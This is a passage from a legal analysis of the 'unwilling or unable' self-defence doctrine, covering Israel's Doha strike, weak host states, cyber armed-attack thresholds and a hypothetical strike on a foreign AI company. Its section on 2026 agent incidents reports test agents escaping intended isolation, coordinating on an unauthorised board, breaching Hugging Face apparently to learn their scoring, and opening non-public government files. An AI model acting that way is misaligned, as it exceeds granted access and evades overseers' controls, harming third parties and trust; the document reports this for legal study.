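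Couzigou also thinks that a host that cannot cope alone must ask other states for help or accept what they offer, including military help if that is necessary and proportionate. If it does neither, she classes it as unwilling rather than unable. She counts a state as unable in itself only if its government can no longer control the group at all. She thinks the threatened state has obligations too, so the United States could not ignore Syria's offer to cooperate against ISIL merely because it did not want to be associated with Assad. Gill and Tibori-Szabó give the threatened state more freedom. They say that once self-defence is necessary, the state need not accept conditions from the host that would make its defence ineffective.

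### Who decides, and on what evidence

The threatened state decides first whether the host state is unwilling or unable. Couzigou defends this by arguing that waiting for an outside body would take too long. Deeks accepts this where the need is urgent, but notes that the Security Council can move quickly when its members agree. The Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. The urgency argument is much weaker when a threat will take months to develop.

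The host can influence the decision by acting against the group or by supplying information. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice observed that a state with exclusive control of its territory often holds the evidence that an injured state needs, so it allowed the injured state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Deeks concludes that a host should be ready to share what it knows if it wants its accuser to draw the right inferences.

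Lawyers disagree about how much proof a threatened state needs. Gill and Tibori-Szabó say it must prove with convincing evidence that the attack happened and who carried it out, though they concede the exact standard is unclear. Daniel Bethlehem's principles let a state act without seeking the host's consent if it has a "strong, reasonable, and objective basis" for thinking that a request would undermine its defence. Suraj Bhaskaran (2021), in a law-review article also called *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, objects that Bethlehem's principles do not explain how to apply such a standard and come close to treating a host that refuses consent as the group's accomplice.

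Bhaskaran prefers Deeks's factors but wants each one judged by what a reasonable state would conclude in the threatened state's position. The threatened state would have to assess the host in good faith, using credible public information, and disclose compelling evidence. It would give the host the benefit of the doubt and judge each case on its merits, so that past disputes did not lead it to ignore a workable plan. Even after finding the host unwilling or unable, it would have to try once more to get the host's consent to a reasonable plan.

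Deeks discusses an objection that also applies to Bhaskaran's standard. The American scholar Matthew Waxman doubts that a "reasonable state" can work like the "reasonable person" of domestic law, because states differ so much in power, wealth and interests. The demand for disclosure is more useful because it does not depend on imagining such a state. Disclosure would do harm where the best evidence comes from spies, but without it other governments would have to trust the threatened state's account.

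Gill and Tibori-Szabó say that after the strike, the Security Council and other states approve, reject or acquiesce in the decision. But many governments are poorly placed to judge it. Bhaskaran points out that the UN does not circulate self-defence reports to all its members and has no authoritative system for identifying and cataloguing them.

The host has to decide how to respond when the strike happens. Gill and Tibori-Szabó say it has no right to interfere with a lawful strike, since there is no self-defence against self-defence. Deeks warns that a host that considers the strike unlawful may respond with force. Each government would be relying on its own reading of the same disputed facts. Deeks found few cases in which the host did use force.

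### Israel's strike in Doha

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft struck a residential and office compound in Doha, Qatar, where senior Hamas officials were negotiating a ceasefire with Israel through Qatar, Egypt and the United States. The main target was Khalil al-Hayya, Hamas's chief negotiator, who had also helped plan its October 2023 attack on Israel, according to internal documents. Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, written soon afterwards, reports that the strike killed five lower-ranking Hamas affiliates and a member of Qatar's security forces, but apparently none of the intended targets.

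Israel gave several reasons for the strike. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the days when "leaders of terror enjoy immunity anywhere" were over, accused Qatar of funding Hamas and housing its leaders in luxury, and warned other states to expel terrorists. He also said the strike was partly retaliation for a deadly Hamas attack at a Jerusalem bus stop the day before and could help end the war. Officials described the gathering as a rare operational opportunity. Only some of these reasons bear on self-defence. Force used to punish a past attack is not defensive unless it also prevents further attacks, and a good opportunity does not make a strike necessary.

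Qatar called the strike a "flagrant violation of sovereignty and international law". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, German Chancellor Friedrich Merz and British Prime Minister Keir Starmer also called it a violation of Qatar's sovereignty. The Security Council condemned it in a press statement that the United States supported. President Donald Trump said that bombing a close ally that was trying to broker peace did not advance Israel's or America's goals. His objection was political, and the others did not discuss whether Qatar had been unwilling to act in the statements Just Security quotes. The reactions are therefore weak evidence of how governments understand the test, though they suggest that few thought Qatar had lost its protection by hosting the men.

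The legal analysis in Just Security carries particular weight because it comes from a lawyer who has advocated the doctrine for more than two decades and has often defended Israeli operations under it. He accepts most of Israel's case. He argues that Hamas's attacks since October 2023 gave Israel a continuing right of self-defence, that force was still necessary because the fighting continued, and that a strike on a few Hamas leaders in Qatar was proportionate because it aimed to disrupt Hamas's command. He doubts only that Qatar, which was plainly able to remove the men, was unwilling to do so.

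Israel had previously demanded that Qatar expel Hamas officials, and Qatar had not complied. But he argues that a host must be unwilling at the time of the strike, and that Israel normally has to make a demand first. He found no public sign of a recent one. Israel might have feared a leak, but he thinks this doesn't excuse the lack of a demand, because the men were not in hiding, as Osama bin Laden had been, and the chance to act was not about to disappear. If a warning had leaked, the men might have fled Qatar, which would at least have achieved the removal Israel had demanded.

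Israel was also using the men's presence in Qatar to negotiate. The evening before the strike, al-Hayya discussed an American ceasefire proposal with Qatar's prime minister, and Qatari officials briefed the Israelis into the early hours. Hamas had reportedly promised an answer within twelve hours, and Israel struck before then. The essay argues that by negotiating, Israel acquiesced in the men's presence for as long as the talks lasted. Israel could have ended the talks, demanded that Qatar act, and waited for its response. If Israel made such a demand in secret, the essay says, it has to disclose the demand to support its case. The essay concludes that the strike was unlawful even on a permissive reading of the doctrine.

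Qatar would fare worse under Couzigou's checklist because it had not arrested or extradited the men. But she too would require Israel to first demand that Qatar meet its obligations. Deeks lets a threatened state draw conclusions from earlier refusals but still wants it to make a new request. The public record shows no such demand or request by Israel, which counts against it under all three approaches.

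Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh, in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, object to treating mediation as evidence of unwillingness at all. They warn that governments may stop offering to mediate if hosting one side's negotiators counts as "harbouring" them. Their objection goes further than the Just Security analysis, under which Qatar was protected mainly because Israel had not made a recent demand and was itself taking part in the talks. Under that analysis, Israel could have left the talks, demanded that Qatar expel the men and, if Qatar refused, lawfully struck them, even if Qatar still hoped to revive the negotiations.

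### The burden on weak states

Critics argue that the test exposes some countries to foreign force much more than others. Ahmed (2013), in *Defending weak states against the "unwilling or unable" doctrine of self-defense*, points to unequal power and information between the striking state and the host state. Weak governments are most at risk because they may not control all their territory even when they genuinely try. Ntina Tzouvala, quoted by Bhaskaran, argues that the test brings back "a hierarchy of States", which other scholars compare with the nineteenth-century practice of giving non-European states a lesser legal status. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh cite Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg's phrase "bombable geographies" for the regions that face repeated strikes while others remain protected.

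Some defenders of the test reply that a government that cannot control its own territory has a weaker claim to be left alone. Bhaskaran rejects this because it makes sovereignty a matter of degree, while the UN Charter treats states as equals. He adds that the threat of a strike alone affects governments, since they may adopt policies that suit stronger states to avoid being labeled "unwilling".

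The record broadly supports the critics. In the cases since 1980, the state that used force was stronger than its host. Bhaskaran describes a divide between the Global North and the Global South, but South Africa, Turkey and Colombia also struck their neighbours, so relative military power explains the pattern better. The strike on Qatar shows that wealth is not enough to protect a small state. The United States, which has its largest Middle East military base in Qatar, did back a Security Council statement on its behalf, but few other hosts could expect that support.

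Supporters do not deny the imbalance. Just Security's analyst treats the doctrine as a compromise between the right to self-defence and the host's sovereignty that limits each a little. Intervening states may strike only people or things directly linked to the attack. Deeks argues that a vague test is worse for weak hosts, because a stronger state can call them unwilling without justifying it. Under her factors, a weak host can protect itself by answering a request, proposing a plan and showing that its forces are improving. These steps help a government with diplomats and police to spare more than one losing a civil war.

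Ahmed thinks clearer criteria are not enough. He proposes that the Security Council gather facts and pass on information, with a role for its Counter-Terrorism Committee and, as a last resort, fact-finding inside the host state. This would address the problem that the state with the weapons usually also controls the evidence. It would work only if the Council's members allowed an inquiry and there were time for one.

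Other writers favor helping the host to act. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh describe a doctoral thesis by Emre Senbabaoglu, which proposes combining defensive measures in a weak state acting in good faith with cooperation and the rebuilding of its institutions. Couzigou puts assistance before force, but under her rule a weak host that declines foreign troops counts as unwilling and can be attacked. A government may have good reason to decline, since Ugandan troops stayed in the Democratic Republic of Congo after its consent had ended.

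## Can a private AI project commit an armed attack?

Under the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, H's failure to restrain the company does not justify force unless the company or its system has attacked V or is about to. V's chances of showing this depend on what the company has done. The company may only be developing a system that V fears. Its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, may have harmed V without anyone intending it, or people may be using the system to kill.

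### How grave an attack must be

In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice treated only "the most grave forms of the use of force" as armed attacks. A cross-border raid by armed bands that a state has sent is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. The Court set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

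The Court applied this standard in *Oil Platforms* (2003). During the Iran-Iraq War, the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf and claimed self-defence. It cited a missile that had hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and a mine that had damaged an American warship. The Court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible, and found that it had not. The Court also held that the missile strike and several other incidents, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack on the United States. It accepted that the mining of a single warship might be enough, but found the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

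V would face the same burden of proof. It would have to show that the company's system caused the harm and how grave the harm was. Evidence that would convince most newspaper readers might not be enough.

The United States rejects the gravity threshold and has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, subject to necessity and proportionality. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) calls this view an outlier because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. Switzerland and the African Union's fifty-five members have expressly endorsed the Court's distinction. If V relied on the American view, it would still have to show that the company had used force, and most governments would judge its strike by the stricter standard.

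### When a cyberattack is grave enough

An AI system would most likely reach V through computer networks. Many governments have published papers on how the law applies to cyber operations, and most of them judge an operation by its consequences. Australia's test is whether a cyber operation causes damage "equivalent to a traditional armed attack", or imminently threatens to. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) traces this approach to *Nicaragua*, which it reads as making scale and effects decisive whatever the weapon or the motive. The African Union takes scale to include how long an attack lasts, what and where the targets are, and which weapons the attacker uses. It defines effects as the extent of the damage.

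New Zealand's example of an armed attack is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling system and causes serious damage and deaths, and Norway's is one that makes an aircraft crash. According to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges without any human controlling it in real time.

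Cyber operations more often disrupt systems than physically damage them. Singapore would treat a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure as an armed attack, and Ireland and Italy also count loss of function. France does too, but excludes cases where the effects are limited or reversible. The Netherlands warned that governments had not agreed on how to treat a cyberattack that has serious effects but causes no death or destruction.

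Economic harm is an even more doubtful case. Schmitt and Pakkam found that only France has clearly said economic damage alone can amount to an armed attack. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli jurist they quote, doubted that purely financial losses would qualify, but thought the case would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, would go further and exclude economic harm even from the ban on the use of force, which he thinks is about violence.

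V could make a strong argument that the harm was grave enough for an armed attack if the company's system shut down V's hospitals for weeks and patients died, but not if it shut down V's banks for an afternoon.

The dispute over whether a private group can commit an armed attack continues in the cyber papers. France, Brazil and the African Union require a state to be behind the attack, while the United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark, Italy and Poland do not. Brazil adds that cyberattacks are especially hard to attribute, so a wider right of self-defence would be easy to abuse.

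Even writers who accept that private groups can commit armed attacks usually have armed groups in mind. Gill and Tibori-Szabó suggest that a cyber operation without immediate physical harm could be an armed attack if it meets three conditions. It must stop a state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, or clearly aim to; be hard to reverse; and come from a state or an "organized armed group". An ordinary software company would not meet the last condition, regardless of what its product had done.

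### Adding small incidents together

V may have suffered many small intrusions rather than a single disaster. The *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, allows a state to add incidents together if they are related, come from one originator or several acting in concert, and together reach the required scale and effects. France and Singapore take the same position. NATO said in 2023 that a cumulative set of cyber activities could amount to an armed attack and could lead it to invoke its collective defence clause.

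Adding incidents together does not lower the threshold for an armed attack, as *Oil Platforms* showed. A hundred data thefts would meet it only if their combined effects were comparable to those of a military assault.

It is also harder to identify a single originator when software is involved. If one company ran a thousand agents on the same project and they damaged V's hospitals one after another, V could reasonably treat the damage as one attack. If a thousand customers caused damage while using the same model for unrelated purposes, the incidents would share a developer, but the customers would not be acting in concert. V could not add an accident at one AI company to an accident at another unless the companies had worked together.

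### A company that only develops a system

On the strict reading of Article 51, V has no right of self-defence against a company that is only training a model in H, however alarming the model is. The African Union leans towards this reading. It calls self-defence against future attacks "controversial" in the cyber context and argues that a restrictive interpretation better protects peace.

Governments that accept self-defence against an imminent attack judge imminence differently. Under the traditional view, which draws on Webster's words about the *Caroline*, imminence depends on how soon the attack will begin. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought this unworkable for cyberattacks, which can begin without warning and do their damage in moments. They preferred the "last window of opportunity" test, under which a state may act if the attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed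 attack and the state will otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. Australia has adopted this test, pointing out that an attack capable of killing many people might begin "in a split-second". France accepts action against an attack that is "imminent and certain" but rejects preventive self-defence.

The last-window test is the most promising for V, and people who fear superintelligence could make a serious argument from it. If a system might escape human control as soon as it was finished, V's last chance to act would come while the company was still building it, which would satisfy the test's requirement about V's opportunity. But the test also requires an attacker who is clearly committed to attacking, and a company that wants to sell software has made no such commitment.

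The most detailed account of imminence for private groups comes from Bethlehem's principles. He would judge whether an attack is imminent from all the circumstances, including:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the expected attack is part of a "concerted pattern of continuing armed activity"
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
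- whether there will be other chances to act effectively in self-defence with less harm to others.

The American and British governments have adopted these factors. Bethlehem adds that a state need not know where an attack will take place or exactly what form it will take if it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one is imminent.

V could argue that the scale of the harm and the lack of a later chance to prevent it count heavily in its favour. The probability of the harm would be in dispute, because experts disagree about whether advanced AI would escape control and what it would do if it did. V could not point to any pattern of armed activity.

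The larger difficulty is that Bethlehem's factors help a state decide whether an attack is coming soon, but they do not make every grave danger an attack. He wrote them with terrorist groups in mind. Such groups have members who mean to kill, intended victims and a time when they will strike, even if the threatened state does not know the details. A risky product has none of these. The company's engineers do not intend to harm V, and if their system did go wrong, its victims might be in H, in V or everywhere. The company may know when training will finish, but nobody has set a date for the harm. Similarly, a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus insecurely may threaten its neighbours without attacking them.

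State practice on planted software also supports this view. Buchan concludes that a state does not use force merely by placing software with attack capabilities inside another state's networks, however large the intrusion, though it may be making an unlawful threat of force. If attack software hidden in V's own power grid is not yet a use of force, it is hard to see how a model that has never left the company's servers in H could be an armed attack.

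Israel and the United States called their February 2026 strikes on Iran pre-emptive. Lawyers quoted by South Africa's Mail & Guardian answered that dangerous capabilities do not make an attack imminent, and President Cyril Ramaphosa said that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence at all. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, found in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the American letter to the Security Council did not identify a legal basis for the attack. Iran had missiles and a long record of hostility to both countries, so V would have a weaker case against a company that had neither.

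The same reasoning applies to the draft treaty that would allow strikes on projects to build superintelligence, and is consistent with the Security Council's condemnation of Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. V's position would change if it obtained evidence of a plan to attack. Messages in which the company's directors discussed using the system to shut down V's power grid would identify an attacker and a target. Evidence that they had begun to carry out the plan could show that an attack was imminent.

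### AI agents that do harm by accident

An AI agent that breaks into V's networks may do something that nobody at the company ordered or wanted. The law does not treat the agent as the attacker. The Australian Army Research Centre's paper argues that autonomous software is a tool of its users and cannot be a separate legal entity. If there has been an armed attack, the company must have committed it, so V has to explain how a company can commit one without intending to.

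Katie Johnston argues in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) that AI does not change the armed attack threshold. The law on resorting to force does not depend on how or why someone decided to use force, and the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention. A mistaken attack can therefore be an armed attack, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Using AI also does not make an attack more or less grave, because gravity depends on scale and effects. She leaves many of the remaining problems to other rules, notably those on attribution.

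Buchan's article is about the ban on force in Article 2(4). Most writers think that a state breaches the ban only if it means to use force, usually against the state that it hits. Buchan disagrees, and relies on how states have reacted to accidents. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China called it a blatant breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". He also points to recent government papers on cyber operations, none of which requires intention. Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected".

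The embassy case is less clear than Buchan suggests, and he concedes that China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Another of his cases supports a negligence standard instead. After the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and therefore unlawful. The cyber papers are stronger evidence because governments wrote them with unintended effects in mind, though a paper can omit a requirement without rejecting it.

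Under Buchan's account of causation, a state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened but for its conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position could have foreseen. A state uses force if it launches a surveillance drone into a forecast storm and the drone crashes on a village, but not if freak weather causes the crash. This makes testing important for AI. A state that deploys a system without reasonable confidence in how it will behave is responsible for almost everything the system does, including attacks that use abilities the system developed after release. A state that tested its system thoroughly, in line with industry standards, could more easily argue that a failure was unforeseeable.

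Neither article settles V's case. Buchan writes about states that deploy AI, and he expressly leaves aside whether the ban on force binds private actors. V would have to borrow his reasoning to show that the company was the legal cause of the harm. Johnston does address armed attacks, but the Court's language in *Oil Platforms* is hard to reconcile with her view. The Court observed that the missile could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, because it was fired from more than 100 kilometres away, and it found no evidence that Iran had laid certain mines with the "specific intention" of harming American ships. These remarks may have been about whether the United States was the victim at all, but H would cite them to argue that an armed attack must be aimed at someone.

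### The agent incidents of 2026

Several AI companies lost control of agents in 2026. In the largest known incident, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably caused it. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

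That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on fifteen computer systems.

An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This incident is legally the closest to V's situation, because an American company's agent got into a foreign government's service. The July breach was mainly an American company's agents attacking another American company, since Hugging Face is also based in the United States.

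On the facts known, none of these incidents comes near an armed attack. Opening files exposes information, which may breach a state's sovereignty and its citizens' privacy, but it does not damage or disable anything. Australia's own test requires damage equivalent to a traditional armed attack. The Hugging Face breach involved far more agents, but what matters is the harm they did, which was breaking into a company's computers. By contrast, Stuxnet destroyed machinery, and the examples New Zealand and Norway give involve a damaged reactor and a crashed aircraft. The incidents would not amount to an armed attack when added together either, because Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were not acting together.

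The American authorities treated the agents as a matter for regulators and legislators, as a government does when it thinks companies have been careless. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating the whole industry, though Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

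After these incidents, a company could hardly say, as it might have before July, that nobody could foresee hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organising a break-in. Under Buchan's test, a state that ran similar agents without better safeguards would be responsible if they caused physical harm abroad, and V could argue that a company should meet the same standard. But foreseeability only helps to show who caused the harm, not whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

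Suppose the company's agents shut down V's hospitals for weeks while trying to complete some unrelated task, and hundreds of patients die. On Johnston's view, the company's good intentions would not prevent this from being an armed attack, if a private company can commit one. V would still have to show that force was necessary, which is harder after an accident than after a deliberate attack. Unlike a terrorist group that wants to go on killing, a company that has caused a disaster by mistake usually has good reason to switch the system off. After the July breach, OpenAI moved to contain its agents and paused some of its training for two weeks. If the agents have stopped and the company is repairing the damage, a strike on its data centre would be punishment, which self-defence does not allow. V's case is strongest if the system is still doing harm and the company cannot or will not stop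 it.

### People who use AI to kill

If the company's own staff use its system to kill people in V, V can identify the company as the attacker. A company that sent armed drones to kill hundreds of V's citizens would be acting as a militia, and calling itself a technology firm would not protect it. Schmitt and Pakkam give Hamas's attacks on Israel in October 2023 as an example of private violence that would unquestionably count as an armed attack if a state had carried it out. The choice of weapon makes no difference. V would still have to show that the killing was grave enough to count as an armed attack and that more was likely to follow.

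More often, the attackers would be the company's customers. Suppose a terrorist group in H pays for ordinary access to the company's model and uses it to guide drones towards V's cities. V may be able to act against the group in self-defence, but the company is a supplier, and in *Nicaragua* the Court did not count even a government's supply of arms as an armed attack. It would be odd to treat a firm that sells general-purpose software more harshly than a government that ships rifles.

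Bethlehem's principles would give V more room, because they would allow force against people who take a direct part in attacks by providing "material support essential to the attacks", if there is a strong, reasonable and objective basis for concluding that they are doing so. The company would not meet this description if it did not know who its customer was. It might if V had proved to its managers that the group was using the model to choose targets, and they had kept the service running because they supported the group. Even then, V would have to explain why it needed to bomb a data centre when H's courts could order the company to close the group's account, which would also cut off the support.

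If the group had copied the model's weights and was running them on its own computers, destroying the company's data centre would not stop the attacks.

### The strikes on drug boats

The United States has already treated private crime as grounds for military force. In September 2025 it began attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs from South America. *Unwilling or Unable? The Legal Controversy Behind U.S. Naval Strikes on Alleged Drug Boats*, an article on the Columbia Undergraduate Law Review website, reports that by 13 November 2025, 20 strikes on 21 vessels had killed at least 80 people. Governments in the region and the victims' families said many of the dead were civilians, mainly fishermen. The United States did not publish evidence that the attacks were necessary.

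In a memo that reached the press in October 2025, the Trump administration described its campaign as a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, whose members it called unlawful combatants. It also claimed that the cartels' actions amounted to an armed attack on the United States. V would need to make the same claim about the company. Drug trafficking causes many deaths, and a government that treats them as the effects of an armed attack could try to treat deaths caused by an AI product the same way.

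The cartels sell drugs to people who choose to buy them, so they did not cause the resulting deaths in the way an attacker does. The cartels are violent, but the American claim depended heavily on the harm done by their drugs. The *Nicaragua* comparison shows how far this stretches the law, because armies do not attack people by selling them harmful products.

The Columbia article argues that cartels are criminal enterprises whose conduct cannot be an armed attack, so the strikes had no basis in Article 51. It overstates part of its case by saying that the International Court of Justice requires a state to have "effective control" of the attackers. The Court uses that test to decide whether conduct is attributable to a state, not whether it is an armed attack. The objection that cartels have not committed an armed attack holds even if one accepts self-defence against private groups, because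 smuggling is not an assault.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated international human rights law and called on the United States to stop them. In his view, drug trafficking is a matter for law enforcement, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against someone who poses an imminent threat to life. The same rule would protect the company's engineers if V could not show that an armed attack had occurred.

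The strikes are also a poor precedent for the unwilling-or-unable doctrine. The Columbia article discusses the doctrine as a possible US justification, but the strikes it describes hit boats in international waters, so the United States did not have to explain why it could use force on another state's land. V would have to explain that, and it would also have to rely on the weakest part of the American argument. If selling a dangerous product abroad were an armed attack, governments could claim a right to bomb foreign cigarette factories, and other states could use the same argument against V's own software companies.

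## How would the test apply to a state that hosts an AI company?

If V can show that the company's system has carried out an armed attack, it must next determine whether the host state is unwilling or unable to end the threat. With a militia, V usually knows which government to ask, because the militia's camp is in one country. With an AI company, this may be less clear, because the company may have its headquarters in one state, its investors in another, rented servers in a third and customers in many others.

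### Which state is the host?

The host is the state V would bomb. Article 2(4) protects the host's territory, so V has to justify the strike to the host's government, whoever owns the building. In its resolution on Iran's campaign in the Gulf, the Security Council condemned attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, although some of the damaged buildings belonged to Amazon, an American company.

The host may not be the state best able to stop the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds on which governments claim authority over a data centre. Under the territorial principle, a state governs what happens on its soil, and under the nationality principle, it governs its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American firm's data centre in H therefore falls under the laws of both H and the United States, and the country whose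 users store data there may also claim authority. Actual control depends on whether the state can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates, and what the governments have agreed.

Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, announced up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded who operated each one, and used the money invested as a rough measure of computing power:

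| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country's own (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American firms ran fewer than one project in five but accounted for nearly half the investment. Many governments build data centres at home to gain control over them, yet local operators account for only a small share of the money in the review. Richardson and colleagues combine their figures with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American firms run 48% of the remaining 46%, Washington could claim authority over about 76% of the total, or about 80% for AI data centres.

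These figures are rough because the review relied on public reports, which cover China poorly, and more than a third of the investment had no known operator. The firm that runs a data centre is also often not the firm whose model runs in it.

The victim state will often have two governments to ask, the host state's and the company's own. For example, the United States might be able to make an American company obey when the host state cannot. The doctrine's usual wording covers only the host state, but force is unnecessary if the company's home state can order the system off. Bombing the servers in the host state may also achieve little, because the company can move its work to servers in another country.

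### Attacks routed through another state's servers

Deeks (2013), in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict*, applies the doctrine to attackers who use servers in a country they have never entered. She begins with a Hezbollah cell in Turkey that shoots down an Israeli jet. The doctrine would govern an Israeli strike on the cell. In her second case, someone breaks into the Israeli air force's control centre, which starts sending faulty coordinates, and two jets crash into the Mediterranean. Israel traces the continuing attack to several servers in Turkey, finds signs of Hezbollah's work in the code, and believes that disabling the servers is the only way to stop the attack.

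Deeks argues that the same test applies. She assumes that a cyberattack with effects like those of a military strike is an armed attack, and that a private group can commit one. In her view, Israel would not breach Article 2(4) merely by sending its response over Turkey's public networks, but it would need a justification for damaging a Turkish server. She also assumes that Israel would choose to respond by cyber means as a matter of policy, though the law does not require this. Her argument therefore supports V more strongly if it disables a server remotely than if it bombs the building.

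Deeks applies five of the six factors from her 2012 article, all but the nature of the threat, and finds that cyberattacks make several of them harder to use. Seeking the host's consent and asking it to act both take time, which a state whose aircraft are crashing may not have. She suggests that states agree on consent in advance. The United States already has treaties that let each party board the other's ships if it suspects them of carrying weapons of mass destruction. V and H could similarly agree that V's technicians may disable certain servers in H if an AI system there starts attacking V's hospitals.

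A request can also defeat its own purpose if H's officials warn the attacker, which can quickly reroute the attack through another country, whereas a militia needs time and money to move its camp. This strengthens the case for the exception Deeks allows when a request would be futile or dangerous, but she warns that too wide an exception would put "a heavy finger on the scales in favor of security over sovereignty". An AI company with servers in several countries could move its agents just as easily, so V would often have a reason to claim this exception.

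Secrecy also complicates the assessment. As with armed groups, V may not want to reveal how it traced the attack, but here H may be just as reluctant to explain how it plans to respond. States can look up each other's tanks and aircraft in published guides, but they hide their cyber capabilities. Deeks concludes that much will depend on how far the two governments already trust each other. Allies will share what they know, while rivals may take each other's silence as a sign of bad faith.

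If H switches off a server, V learns almost at once whether the attack has stopped, whereas a military operation against a militia may take weeks to prepare. Deeks thinks this speed makes it more reasonable to let the host try first, unless the attack is so severe that there is no time for trial and error. H could begin by cutting the power to a data centre.

If H's plan would harm bystanders and V could stop the attack without harming anyone, Deeks thinks V could credibly argue that H is "unable" to act responsibly. V could rarely use this argument to justify bombing a data centre, because bombing it would usually do more harm than switching it off. Cyber operations can also spread damage. In 2008, when the American military dismantled a Saudi website, it accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers, some in Texas and Germany.

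### Terranova's proposal to drop "unable"

Terranova addressed AI directly in 2023, but she wrote about armed groups that use AI weapons, not companies that develop AI. She worries that cheap commercial technology will let such groups outmatch the governments of the poorest countries, some of which struggle to provide affordable broadband. Defences such as radar and interceptors are expensive and need skilled staff. If a group launched attacks from one of these countries, its government would almost always count as unable to stop the group, and stronger states could use force there under the present test.

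Her evidence that armed groups will adopt these weapons is suggestive. She cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state actors, almost all of them between August 2016 and March 2020. In a survey of experts, 44% thought terrorists were very likely to use AI maliciously, and the rest thought it somewhat likely. She acknowledged that there was no evidence yet of armed groups using AI directly. The drone attacks show that such groups adopt cheap technology quickly, but not that their host governments would be helpless against AI.

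Terranova would remove "unable" from the test in every context, not just for new technology. A threatened state could use force only if the host refused both to deal with the threat itself and to accept enough help to do so. In her example, terrorists in a very poor country send a swarm of semi-autonomous drones to attack crowds abroad. The threatened state would first have to offer the host government its own more advanced defences. The host could set limits, such as accepting technical help but not foreign troops, as long as the help it accepted could reasonably be expected to defeat the group.

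This would protect weak governments that act in good faith, but it would slow a threatened state's response, and the drones may already be in the air by the time help arrives. A country whose government has collapsed may have nobody who can accept the offer. If the host's officials sympathise with the group, they may warn it of a joint operation. Terranova requires only "reasonable efforts" to cooperate, which would probably excuse a state under continuing attack from waiting for an answer.

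Terranova's proposal also brings inability back in another form. If the threatened state decides after a joint operation that the help the host allowed was not enough, she would let it take further action without the host's approval. The threatened state could then attack a host that had cooperated fully, based on its own judgment that the host had failed. In practice, the change would mostly add a stage before force, but that stage would be useful because a joint operation lets a second government check the evidence.

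V would lose little from the change in a dispute about an AI company. Advanced AI needs large data centres, which are mostly in countries with functioning police and courts. If such a government is unable to act, it is more likely to lack the legal power, or the expertise to tell what the system is doing, than to lack police or courts. V could supply the expertise by sharing its evidence and sending engineers, and H could pass an emergency law. A host that accepted this help would keep its protection under Terranova's rule, even if it could not have acted alone. Her original concern would apply again if someone copied the company's model and ran it on hidden servers in a country with a weak government.

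If states kept the "unable" part of the test, Terranova would want any state using force to show that it could deal with the threat better than the host could. That state would compare both states' resources and their responses to earlier threats, and could include the comparison in its letter to the Security Council. This would be hard for V to show. Its aircraft could destroy a building, but V would have to explain why that would stop software that may have copies elsewhere, when H could not stop it by seizing the servers. The requirement would not bind V, however, because Terranova leaves the final decision to the threatened state even if the comparison is inconclusive.

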